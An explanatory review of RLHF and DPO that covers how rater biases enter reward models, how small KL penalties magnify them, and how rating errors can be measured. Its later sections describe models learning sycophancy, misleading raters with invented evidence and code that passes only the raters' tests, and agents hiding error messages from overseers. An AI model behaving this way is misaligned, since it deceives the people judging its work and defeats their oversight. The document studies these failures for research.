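# Correcting Biased Human Feedback and Helping Raters Find Errors in Language Model Outputs

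## How human ratings train a model, and the ways ratings go wrong

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. A developer first trains the model to predict text and then to imitate good answers. Next, people compare pairs of the model's answers and pick the better one in each pair, and the developer adjusts the model to write more answers like the ones they picked. The method suits qualities such as helpfulness or a good tone, which people recognise more easily than they define and which nobody can write a program to score.

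The weakness of training on human ratings is that raters misjudge answers. They skim, disagree about what a good answer is, favour long or flattering answers over accurate ones, and miss errors in subjects they do not know. The training procedure cannot separate these judgments from sound ones, so the model learns from both. Researchers have tried to measure the errors, clean the data, change the training and give raters better tools. Which of these helps depends on the kind of error, and following a single judgment through the training shows why.

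### From one judgment to a changed model

A rater (a person who judges model outputs for training or evaluation) sees a prompt and two answers. Suppose the prompt asks why bread rises. Answer A explains yeast and carbon dioxide in three sentences, and answer B takes a page, with headings. The rater picks A. This choice is stored as a comparison, which in its simplest form contains the prompt x, the preferred answer y_w and the rejected answer y_l (w and l stand for "winner" and "loser"). It doesn't include the rater's reasons or show whether the choice was easy or close to a coin toss.

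To learn from such records, developers need an assumption about how a choice relates to the quality of the answers. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that every answer has a score r, and that the chance of a rater preferring one answer depends only on the difference between the two scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(d) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}$$

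The function σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%. A difference of 1 gives 73%, a difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. So if A scores one point above B, 27 raters in 100 should still choose B. The formula allows for only one kind of inconsistency among raters, because, as *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) observes, it treats each comparison as a noisy but unbiased measurement of the gap in quality.

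Nobody knows the scores in advance, so developers train a second network, the reward model, to estimate them. It is often a copy of the language model with an added layer that outputs a single number. Its training minimises this loss, averaged over all the comparisons:

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

Each comparison pushes the score of the preferred answer up and that of the rejected answer down. The strength of the push is one minus the probability that the reward model gave to the recorded choice. If the reward model scores A one point above B, another vote for A widens the gap with strength 0.27, and a vote for B narrows it with strength 0.73. When 73% of the votes go to A, the pushes cancel and the gap stays at 1. In general, over many votes on one pair or on many similar pairs, the gap settles at ln(p/(1−p)), where p is the share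 of votes for A. The gap depends only on this share, so the scores come out the same whether raters picked A for its accuracy or for its layout.

The developer then turns to the language model under training, known as the policy and written π. It writes answers to prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Pursuing the score without limit would be a mistake, because the reward model is accurate only for answers resembling those that the raters compared. The objective therefore includes a cost for moving away from the reference model π_ref, the model from which preference training starts:

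$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The second term is the KL penalty. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, D_KL, is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the answers the policy writes. It is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as their probabilities differ more. The coefficient β sets the size of the penalty per unit of divergence. The penalty also keeps the policy from producing only a few high-scoring answers.

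This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The solution multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/β), and Z(x) is the constant that makes the resulting probabilities add up to one. If the reference model writes two answers equally often and their scores differ by 1, then at β = 1 the best policy writes the higher-scoring answer 2.7 times as often as the other, which matches the raters' 73% preference. At β = 0.5 the ratio is 7.4, and at β = 0.1 it is about 22,000. A small β can therefore turn a modest preference among raters into a near certainty in the policy, whether or not that preference was correct.

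Computing Z(x) would mean summing over every answer the model could write, so developers cannot simply apply the solution. Classical RLHF approaches it by repeated sampling and scoring, usually with a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a shorter route. They rearranged the solution to express the score through the policy:

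$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt. Since the term with Z(x) is identical for both answers, it cancels. Putting the rest into the reward model's loss gives the loss for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on the comparisons with no separate reward model:

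$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

At the start the policy equals the reference model, so the difference inside σ is zero. Training then raises the probability of y_w relative to y_l, giving more weight to a comparison the more strongly the policy's ranking contradicts the recorded preference. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simple version without this weight could make the model's output degenerate. With the weight, DPO matched or outperformed PPO at controlling sentiment, summarising and single-turn dialogue, on models of up to 6 billion parameters.

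The same weight causes problems when a record is wrong. Suppose the policy correctly favours A over B, with a difference of 2 inside σ. A mistaken record with B as the winner then has weight 0.88, about seven times the 0.12 given to another record with A as the winner. Several later versions of the loss are designed to limit this effect.

### Where human comparisons enter training in 2026

Human comparisons now supply only part of the training signal. For some tasks, a program can check the answer, for example by running tests on code or matching a number. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on this stage of training, recommends making tasks checkable wherever possible, because a program gives the same score every time and costs almost nothing to run. Programs mostly can't check open-ended helpfulness, so developers rely on learned reward models or on AI judges, which are language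 models that rate outputs in place of a human or alongside one. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a system that uses all of these methods: fixed rules for things like format, a language model that scores answers against a reference answer, and, for queries with no reference answer, a reward model trained on human preference data.

NVIDIA's report on its latest open models, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), gives an example of this division of labour. During the main reinforcement learning stage, the developers sent each sample to whichever checker or reward model fitted the task. In one programming environment, they compiled the policy's code and ran it on tests, giving a reward of 1 for full credit and 0 otherwise. For the model that specialised in reasoning, an AI judge verified answers in mathematics and science. For chat, by contrast, NVIDIA trained an "alignment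 teacher" primarily by RLHF, using data that included newly collected preferences. A reward model compared each of the teacher's responses with a fixed response from another company's model. The final Super model then learned from several such specialised teachers. The alignment teacher handled 20% of the prompts in the first round and 30% in the second, which aimed at chat quality.

The reward model in that system is a language model. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), on a related NVIDIA model, describes how this type of reward model works. Given a conversation and two candidate answers, it writes out the answers' strengths and weaknesses, then gives each a helpfulness score and ranks them. Human judgments enter through its training data. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), developers trained it on the HelpSteer3 dataset, on part of a public collection of human votes between chatbots, and on some synthetic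 safety data. The title of *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes HelpSteer3 as human-annotated. If the reward model picks up a tendency from the people who provided these judgments, that tendency can affect every automated comparison it later makes.

Some developers collect no new ratings. The RLHF stage of the *Rufus-Air* (2026) training recipe uses an existing open reward model. It leaves out prompts with complex constraints and prompts for agents because the reward model could not assess them reliably. People also check reward models. For *MiniMax-M1* (2025), developers built a human-annotated benchmark for this purpose, with particular attention to cases that rule-based checkers got wrong.

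The companies behind the best-known closed models give less detail, but they also still use human preferences. The system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic published in 2026, lists "preference selection" first among its crowd workers' jobs, ahead of safety evaluation and adversarial testing. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company combines several reward signals, which in one update included users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It also looks at users' side-by-side preferences when it tests a candidate model on a small group before release. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much each signal counts. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports that production systems, including DeepSeek-V4, increasingly use written scoring criteria, and that developers often document the practice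 only in part.

### Four faults in ratings

A rater who skims or clicks on the wrong side of the screen makes a random label error, a mistaken comparison whose direction is unrelated to any feature of the answers. These errors average out as more judgments are collected. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) write that disagreement is mostly random, and pooling the ratings recovers the signal, when raters understand the question in the same way, hold stable views, and use an interface that captures those views without distortion. They think many comparisons between a clearly better and a clearly worse answer meet these conditions.

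Shared bias is a tendency common to many raters to favour a feature that is not quality, such as length, formatting or a name that suggests a particular gender. More raters with the same bias do not remove it. A small calculation shows the difference. Let three raters judge each pair, each of them wrong 25% of the time, and take the majority's choice. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong when exactly two of them err or when all three do:

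$$3 \times 0.25^2 \times 0.75 + 0.25^3 = 0.156$$

The error rate falls from 25% to 15.6%. If the three raters are wrong on the same items, the majority is wrong on them too, and the rate stays at 25%. Real rating teams probably fall between these cases, so the last column below adds a mixed case in which every rater errs on the same 10% of items and independent errors on the other items bring each rater's total to 25%.

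| Raters per item | Majority wrong, independent errors | Majority wrong, same items | Majority wrong, mixed case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 3 | 15.6% | 25% | 16.7% |
| 5 | 10.4% | 25% | 13.2% |
| 9 | 4.9% | 25% | 10.8% |

In the mixed case, no number of raters brings the error below 10%. With three raters, the error is close to that for independent errors, so a team that saw an improvement with three could easily expect too much from nine. Agreement between raters doesn't show that their majority vote is accurate. Two raters with independent errors agree on only 62.5% of items, while two who err on the same items agree on all of them, even though majority votes are more accurate when errors are independent.

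A bias that raters share is hard to detect from their votes. Suppose two answers are equally good, one is longer, and raters' liking for length is worth one point of score. Then 73% of them choose the longer answer, exactly as if it were better by one point. Ferrara and colleagues proved more generally that comparisons cannot show how much of the average rater's preference for a feature is bias and how much reflects better answers. Comparisons can still show how much more one rater favours the feature than another does, provided that the raters' assignments overlap enough. Somebody has to separate shared bias from quality using a judgement that doesn't come from the data, for instance that a signature at the end of an answer should not affect its score.

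Errors that seem specific to one rater can also be shared by many. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers whether working conditions change a rater's judgments during a session. If the same conditions affect many raters in the same way, the resulting errors would act like a shared bias, and pooling ratings would not remove them.

Some disagreement between raters isn't error, because people want different things from an answer. The standard Bradley-Terry model can't represent such differences. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review of the method, points out that the model assumes all raters share one underlying preference mechanism. If 60% of raters firmly want blunt advice and 40% firmly want gentle advice, the fitted score gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. The gap would be the same in a population where everyone slightly preferred bluntness.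 Removing the 40%'s votes as mistakes would make the data more consistent, but it would make the model worse for those raters. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) makes the related point that the method of combining valid but conflicting judgments determines which of them the model can learn from.

It is easy to confuse a difference in raters' values with a difference in how they read the instructions. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of the word "helpful", which one rater may understand as informative, another as emotionally supportive and a third as actionable. Each rater can be consistent, so repeating the question will not expose the problem. The developer should rewrite the instructions if raters have only read the word differently, but if they have different values, it may make sense to adapt the model to different users. Ghafouri and colleagues also warn that some ratings express no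 preference, as when a rater must score a routine greeting, and they recommend excluding such ratings or giving them less weight. In other cases, raters form a preference on the spot from whatever the wording or the order of the answers makes salient. If all raters see the same wording, it can also bias them in the same direction.

Raters also misjudge answers because they cannot detect some errors. A function may work on every input the rater thinks of but fail on an empty list. A confident paragraph about a drug may give a dose that only a pharmacist would question. A careful rater who isn't swayed by length or flattery may still prefer these answers, and colleagues with the same background will probably agree. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe, which a language model should know about but not repeat as fact. If half the raters believe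 it too, their ratings will not train the model to avoid it.

Such errors belong under "same items" in the table, next to shared bias, but they need a different remedy. A developer who suspects a bias toward length can measure length and correct for it. The empty-list and wrong-dose errors share no measurable feature that a developer could correct for in the same way. To catch them, the rater needs information that was not on the screen, such as the result of running the code, an expert's opinion, or a comment that points to the faulty line.

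## How training magnifies what raters get wrong

A slight bias among raters can become a strong bias in the trained model. Suppose two answers are equally good but one flatters the user, and raters pick the flattering one 55% of the time. The reward model then scores it ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2, above the plain one. At β = 0.1, the best policy multiplies the odds of flattery by e^(0.2/0.1) = e², or about 7.4. A model that flattered half the time before training does so about 88% of the time afterwards.

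### How the KL penalty sets the size of the effect

If a share p of raters' choices goes to the flattering answer, and the model flatters with probability q before training, its probability q′ afterwards satisfies

$$\frac{q'}{1-q'} = \frac{q}{1-q}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The raters' odds enter with the exponent 1/β, which is why a lean of five percentage points can grow so large. For p = 55%, the results are:

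| β | Odds of flattery multiplied by | Model that started at 50% | Model that started at 10% | Model that started at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 55% | 12% | 1.2% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 60% | 14% | 1.5% |
| 0.2 | 2.7 | 73% | 23% | 2.7% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 88% | 45% | 7.0% |
| 0.05 | 55 | 98% | 86% | 36% |

At β = 1, a model that started at 50% matches the raters' 55%, and any smaller β exaggerates their preference. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) attributes this to the KL penalty itself, calls the extreme case "preference collapse", and proposes a different penalty that would make the policy match the raters' preferences. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives a similar tendency for rewards that are either 0 or 1, because any advantage in reward outweighs closeness to the original model once β is small enough. Even a tiny penalty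 prevents total collapse, as *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows for rewards that contain errors, but the policy can still come arbitrarily close to writing only bad answers as β shrinks.

Raising β would reduce the flattery, but it would also weaken every other preference the model learned from raters, including useful ones. Suppose raters prefer an accurate answer to a vague one 70% of the time, and the model starts out writing each equally often. After training at β = 0.1, it writes the accurate answer 99.98% of the time, but at β = 1 it does so only 70% of the time.

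These figures assume only two kinds of answer, a reward model that has learned the raters' preference exactly, and training that reaches the optimum. Real training meets none of these conditions fully, but experiments also suggest that training magnifies raters' biases. In the *BA-DPO* experiments, the model initially signed its answers with each group of names equally often, and DPO shifted it towards the names that the simulated raters favoured. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), which traced reward models' biases to their training data, concludes that standard pipelines magnify subtle patterns in the data into misaligned preferences.

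Training may magnify raters' preference for familiar text in the same way. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites research that attributes the narrow range of aligned models' writing partly to this preference. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes a study in which imitation training preserved the variety of a model's answers and DPO reduced it. After alignment, all the answers to a given question had the same meaning for between 40% and 79% of the questions in a test of truthfulness. Raters' preference is probably not the only cause, because a small β narrows a model's output under almost any reward.

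### What decides whether flattery grows or shrinks

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training makes a model more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. They consider prompts in which the user states or implies a false belief. Let A be 1 if an answer endorses the belief and 0 if it corrects it. Because the best policy reweights answers by e^(r/β), the change in the average of A is a covariance under the reference model:

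$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[A] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[A] = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left(A,\; e^{r/\beta}\right)$$

(Their formulas use β for the inverse quantity, so a large β there means a weak penalty.) Agreement grows when agreeing answers tend to have larger weights e^(r/β) than correcting answers, and shrinks when they tend to have smaller ones. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that the direction depends on bias in the comparisons, so the result doesn't show that RLHF always increases sycophancy.

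If the reference model agrees with probability q, and m₁ and m₀ are the average weights of agreeing and correcting answers, the change becomes

$$q' - q = \frac{q(1-q)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z(x)}$$

In the flattery example, q is 0.5, m₁ is 7.44, m₀ is 1 and Z is 4.22, so the change is 0.38 and the model goes from 50% to 88%. Shapira and colleagues note that q(1−q) is close to zero for a model that is confident of the facts whatever the user believes, so such a model should barely change. But it changes more as β falls. In the table above, a model that started at 1% reaches 36% at β = 0.05.

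When β is large, e^(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, so the condition for agreement to grow is simply that agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones. Shapira and colleagues call the difference between these averages the mean reward gap. When β is small, comparing averages can give the wrong prediction, because the exponential gives most of the weight to the highest scores. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while 99 in 100 correcting answers score 0 and the remaining one scores 3. The agreeing answers have a much higher average, and at β = 1 training raises agreement from 50% to 70%. At β = 0.1, the rare corrections that score 3 outweigh everything else, and agreement falls almost to zero. Similarly, rare high-scoring agreeing answers can make agreement grow even when correcting answers score higher on average.

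Some developers sample N answers and keep the one the reward model scores highest, instead of training the policy further. This method is known as best-of-N. Shapira and colleagues derive a similar covariance for this case, with the answer's rank in place of its score. Because only the ranking matters, a tiny bias can have a large effect. For example, if the scores differ only because flattery raises them slightly, the highest-scoring of four answers is flattering whenever at least one of the four is. If the model flatters half the time, the probability of this is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%.

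### When raters' bias produces the reward gap

Only comparisons between an agreeing and a correcting answer can show how raters value agreement against correction. For each such pair, let P be the chance that a rater prefers the agreeing answer. Shapira and colleagues average the log-odds over these mixed pairs:

$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\ln\frac{P(y_{\text{agree}} \succ y_{\text{correct}})}{1-P(y_{\text{agree}} \succ y_{\text{correct}})}\right]$$

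If raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry model and data are unlimited, B equals the mean reward gap. For example, if raters favor agreement with 55% probability in every comparison, B is 0.2.

A developer who counts only how often agreement wins can wrongly predict whether training will raise or lower sycophancy. Suppose that 90% of agreeing answers win 60% of their comparisons with corrections, and the other 10%, which are absurd, win only 1%. Agreement wins 54% of the time overall, but B is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09. A weak training push would therefore reduce sycophancy, even though raters prefer agreement in most comparisons.

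Real choices don't fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Shapira and colleagues constructed an example with four answers in which B is 0.32 but the fitted reward gap is −0.07. They also proved that the mean gap is at least B − ε/(δ(1−δ)), where ε is the reward model's average error in predicting the choices on mixed pairs and all the probabilities lie between δ and 1−δ. This bound covers strong biases better than slight ones. With δ = 0.1, an average error of two percentage points subtracts 0.22, which removes the guarantee for a bias as small as 55%.

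Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters favour agreement. A rater who shares the user's belief may mistake the agreeing answer for the correct one, and even a rater who doesn't share it may find a supportive answer appealing. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. They didn't test this, but an inexpensive experiment could do so by having the author of each prompt and an independent rater judge the same answers.

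### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues derive a correction that stops training from raising agreement. Among all policies that agree with the false belief no more often than the reference model does, they look for the one closest, in KL divergence, to the policy that ordinary RLHF would produce. The solution is ordinary RLHF with a lower reward for agreeing answers:

$$r_{\text{corr}} = r - \lambda A, \qquad \lambda = \max\left(0,\; \beta \ln \frac{m_1}{m_0}\right)$$

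In the flattery example, λ is 0.1 × ln 7.44, or about 0.2. This cancels the raters' bias exactly, so the model stays at 50%. Where ordinary training would already reduce agreement, λ is zero. Calculating a separate λ for every prompt would take a lot of computation, so the paper also describes a single penalty that holds the average across prompts.

The derivation is theoretical and was not tested by training a model with the penalty. In earlier work, Papadatos and Freedman reduced sycophancy in best-of-N selection by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward. To train with the penalty, a developer would need a detector of agreement that keeps working while the policy trains against it. Users often imply their beliefs, and answers can endorse them through selective framing, so the detector will make errors that the policy can exploit. The penalty also applies only where the user's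 belief is false, so someone must first establish that it is. It keeps sycophancy at the reference model's level, so any sycophancy already in that model remains.

### How often reward models favour agreement

Shapira and colleagues measured the gap in practice by adding a mistaken suggestion from the user, or a challenge such as "Are you sure?", to factual questions. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user and 64 when told to be accurate. Three open reward models, trained on human comparisons and with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, scored the answers. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the answers written to support the user scored higher on average than those written to be accurate. The largest reward model did no better than the smallest.

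They then used best-of-N to select among answers written by a different model. As N increased, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward model favoured agreement and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. This second model also became more sycophantic after PPO training.

The 30–40% figure is less certain than the direction of the effect. The instruction to support the user may have made answers warmer or more assertive, and the study did not control for length or sentiment, so part of the gap may reflect style. Some prompts also contained no falsehood, such as one in which the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue. Still, the reward models scored correction above agreement on most prompts, so a developer who penalised agreement on every prompt would often be correcting for a bias the reward models didn't have.

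### Training that raises the score and lowers the quality

In the flattery example both answers were equally good, so training changed the model's manner without making it less accurate. Errors that raters cannot see do make a model less accurate. They can also lead to over-optimisation, in which a developer trains the model so heavily to raise an imperfect score that its true quality falls while the score rises.

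Suppose a model writes three kinds of answer. Ordinary ones make up 89.9%, with a true quality of 0 and a score of 0. Good ones make up 10%, with a quality of 1 and a score of 1. The last 0.1% are wrong but so convincing that raters like them best. Their quality is −1 and their score is 2. The best policy then has these averages:

| β | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.10 | 0.10 |
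| 1 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.25 | 1.22 | 0.27 |
| 0.1 | 2.00 | −0.99 |

At first, training helps, because good answers are much more common than convincing wrong ones. As β falls further, convincing wrong answers replace the good ones, while the average score keeps rising. A developer who watched only the score would not notice that the answers were getting worse, and a sample of a few hundred answers from the original model might include no convincing wrong ones.

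Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training has this effect on real raters. They trained models of about 7 billion parameters with PPO on two tasks. In QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (word pieces), the model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. In APPS, a set of programming problems, it wrote a Python program. People then judged outputs from before and after training on 250 questions per task, without being told which model had written them. The QuALITY raters were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per item and could consult the passage. The APPS raters were 10 students with Python experience, who had ten minutes per item and could run their own tests.

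Wen and colleagues built the training rewards to stand in for human judgment. On QuALITY, they tried one reward model trained on ratings of similar arguments, which people had given without a time limit, and another trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. On APPS, a program earned the reward if it passed the two simplest tests, because raters in a pilot study had written only a few simple tests themselves. Accuracy barely improved in any of the three settings, but raters approved more outputs and accepted more of the wrong ones:

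| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| QuALITY, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| APPS, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After the models were trained, the false-positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that raters accepted, rose by 24.1 percentage points in the first QuALITY setting and by 18.3 on APPS. Raters on APPS spent slightly longer per program than before and wrote slightly more tests, so the rise there did not come from less effort. The QuALITY model learned to invent or select evidence and to argue more consistently for wrong answers. The APPS model wrote tangled programs that passed the raters' tests. One of these programs passed every test its rater wrote but only 27% of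 the full set. The original model's program was clearer and passed 58% of the full set, but it failed the rater's first test.

As a control, Wen and colleagues also trained models with true correctness as the reward. Accuracy improved and false positives rose much less, which suggests that the damage came from the flawed reward rather than from PPO alone.

### The dispute over Wen and colleagues' results

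Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the study's code and found that the training had withheld essential information. The QuALITY reward models never received the passage, so they could score arguments only on how plausible they sounded. The policy received only about the first 482 tokens. In the paper's check, GPT-4o rated about 86–88% of these shortened passages as insufficient to answer the question. Without that information, a policy can do little but guess and argue well. On APPS, the training cut off the problem description in roughly a third of cases.

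They then repeated the Chatbot Arena version of the QuALITY experiment. With the original set-up, the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly, which is over-optimisation. They then gave the policy and the reward model the full passage, switched to a newer model that could read it, and had the policy reason before answering. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%.

Chandna and colleagues attribute the over-optimisation entirely to the missing text, but one of their own tests doesn't fit this. When they withheld the text again while keeping the newer model and prompts, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text explains why the policy could not learn to be right, but its accuracy may have stopped falling because of the change of model or prompts. They didn't test those two changes separately, repeat the human study or rerun the other two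 settings.

Wen and colleagues replied that the limits were deliberate, since hurried raters don't read a whole passage either. This reply has some merit, but their paper presents the training as standard practice and does not mention the missing text. The criticism does not change the finding that their raters accepted more wrong outputs after training. However, the size of that increase does not reliably predict what happens when the policy and the reward model can both read the source. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in products trained on users' feedback.

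### Raters who see only part of the work

A developer can supply a missing passage. It is harder to show a rater everything an AI agent did over thousands of commands, web pages and files. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed what RLHF learns when raters see only part of the work. In their model, the rater sees an observation o, such as a log, and forms a belief B(s|o) about which sequence of events s produced it. The rater then judges the work by its expected value under that belief:

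$$G_{\text{obs}}(o) = \sum_s B(s \mid o)\, G(s)$$

G(s) is the true value of the events. Ordinary RLHF treats the rater's choices as judgments of G, but it learns G_obs, which is how good the work looks. Lang and colleagues show that DPO has the same problem.

One of their examples is an agent that installs software and can suppress error messages. Suppose skipping the installation is worth 0, a failure with a visible error is worth −1, and a failure with a hidden error is worth −3 because the user later has to track down the fault without an error message. A rater who sees no message doesn't know whether the agent skipped the installation or hid a failure. If the rater thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure, a run with no error message looks worth 0.2 × (−3) = −0.6, which is better than the −1 for a visible error. As long as the rater puts that chance below one third, training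 teaches the agent to hide its errors.

Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. Raters overestimate the trained policy's work more than they would the truly best policy's, so the trained policy looks better to them. The opposite fault is overjustification, in which the policy spends effort correcting raters' underestimates and does worse work as a result. In their second example, a successful installation normally leaves no message, and a rater who is too suspicious of silence teaches the agent to print a long log that nobody wants. They proved that when what happened fully determines what the rater sees, a policy that looks best to raters but isn't truly best must show at least one of these faults, provided that the truly best policy doesn't also look best.

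Adjusting the training for raters' beliefs may not be enough, even if the developer knows exactly what those beliefs are. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so raters' choices reveal only the average value they place on the two cases, weighted by how likely they think each one is. If a rater thinks both are equally likely, values of 5 and 1 lead to the same choices as values of 1 and 5, although they call for opposite behaviour. Lang and colleagues use the term "ambiguity" for all such differences in value, which average to zero under every belief the rater can hold. They prove that even unlimited comparisons cannot remove it.

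For the same reason, a developer cannot repair these ratings by reweighting them. When errors are random, raters still pick the correct choice more often than the wrong one, so a method that estimates the flip rate can recover the preference. Here the two cases produce identical comparisons, so any rule that weights, flips or discards comparisons by their content will give the same result for both. Adding more raters who read the same log will not change this.

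Modelling the rater's belief can work when the ambiguity is absent. In four small simulations by Lang and colleagues, it found the best policy in three, while ordinary RLHF found it in none. They attributed one of those successes to luck, because their theory predicted that some ambiguity remained. The simulations also used known beliefs, whereas a developer would have to estimate what each rater assumes about events they didn't see. Lang and colleagues therefore also suggest giving raters more information, either by mixing in some costly ratings based on everything the agent did or by letting raters question the model about what the log leaves out, which would help only if the model answered truthfully.

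## Measuring errors in ratings and telling them from real disagreement

A developer can check a set of ratings for errors before training on it. The same rater can judge a pair of outputs twice, several raters can judge the same pair, and experts can establish the right answer for a sample. Each check misses some kinds of error, so ratings that pass one check may still contain many errors.

### Repeat ratings

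In a repeat rating, a rater judges the same pair of answers a second time, after enough time to forget the first choice and preferably with the answers in reverse order. If the choice changes, at least one of the judgments didn't express a stable preference. The rater may have been careless or may have found the answers about equally good.

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared two answers to their own past queries, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Ten of them returned after three days and judged 75 pairs again. They preferred the same answer as before in 68.0% of cases, or 73.9% (34 of 46) where they had first called it "much better" and 58.6% (17 of 29) where they had called it "slightly better". The scale also offered "about the same", so some of the changed judgments may be ties rather than reversals. The gap between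 strong and slight preferences is only about 1.4 standard errors, so it could be chance. The researchers nevertheless trained and tested their reward model only on the 291 pairs with a clear preference, out of 673 where participants had preferred either answer.

Some judgments are much more stable. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people scored how similar two answers were on a five-point scale, and every repeat score was within one point of the original. Similarity is probably easier to judge consistently than overall quality.

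Ghafouri and colleagues looked for accidental repeats in two existing datasets, where people had scored items on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, they found 683 cases in which one rater had scored two nearly identical items. The two scores differed by at least 15 points in 19.9% of these cases. One rater scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, people rate how harmful a prompt is, and 16.7% of scores for differently worded prompts with the same meaning were more than 30 points apart. One rater scored two versions of a request to sabotage a nuclear reactor at 100 and 0.

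Repeat ratings cannot reveal a bias that a rater applies every time. *From Citations to Contributions* (2026) found that a language model reproduced its own assessments of research papers more closely than people reproduced theirs, but warned that the model might be repeating the same bias. Consistent averages can also hide a bias if the raters share it. For *LLMAdBench* (2026), a dataset of preferences about advertising in chatbot answers, researchers repeatedly split the ratings into random halves and compared the results. The reliability was 0.966 without an advertising label and 0.975 with one. There were evidently enough ratings to estimate the average preference reliably, but a bias common to the raters would appear in both halves.

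### Agreement between raters

Two raters who choose sides at random still agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if each rater assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they actually did. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. In a two-way comparison with the sides in random order, p_e is 50%, so 73% agreement gives a kappa of 0.46.

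Chance agreement is much higher when raters give most items the same label. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that 89% of people's scores for factual consistency in SummEval, a dataset of scored summaries, were 5 out of 5. Two people drawing scores at random from that distribution would agree 80% of the time, so an observed agreement of 85% would give a kappa of only 0.26. Scores for relevance were more spread out, with chance agreement of 32%, so the same observed agreement would give a kappa of 0.78.

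Allowing ties also affects the measured agreement rate. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), people compared research ideas and could declare a tie. Two people gave exactly the same verdict in 44% of cases and picked opposite sides in only 10%. A developer who counted every mismatch as a conflict would greatly overestimate how often people picked opposite sides.

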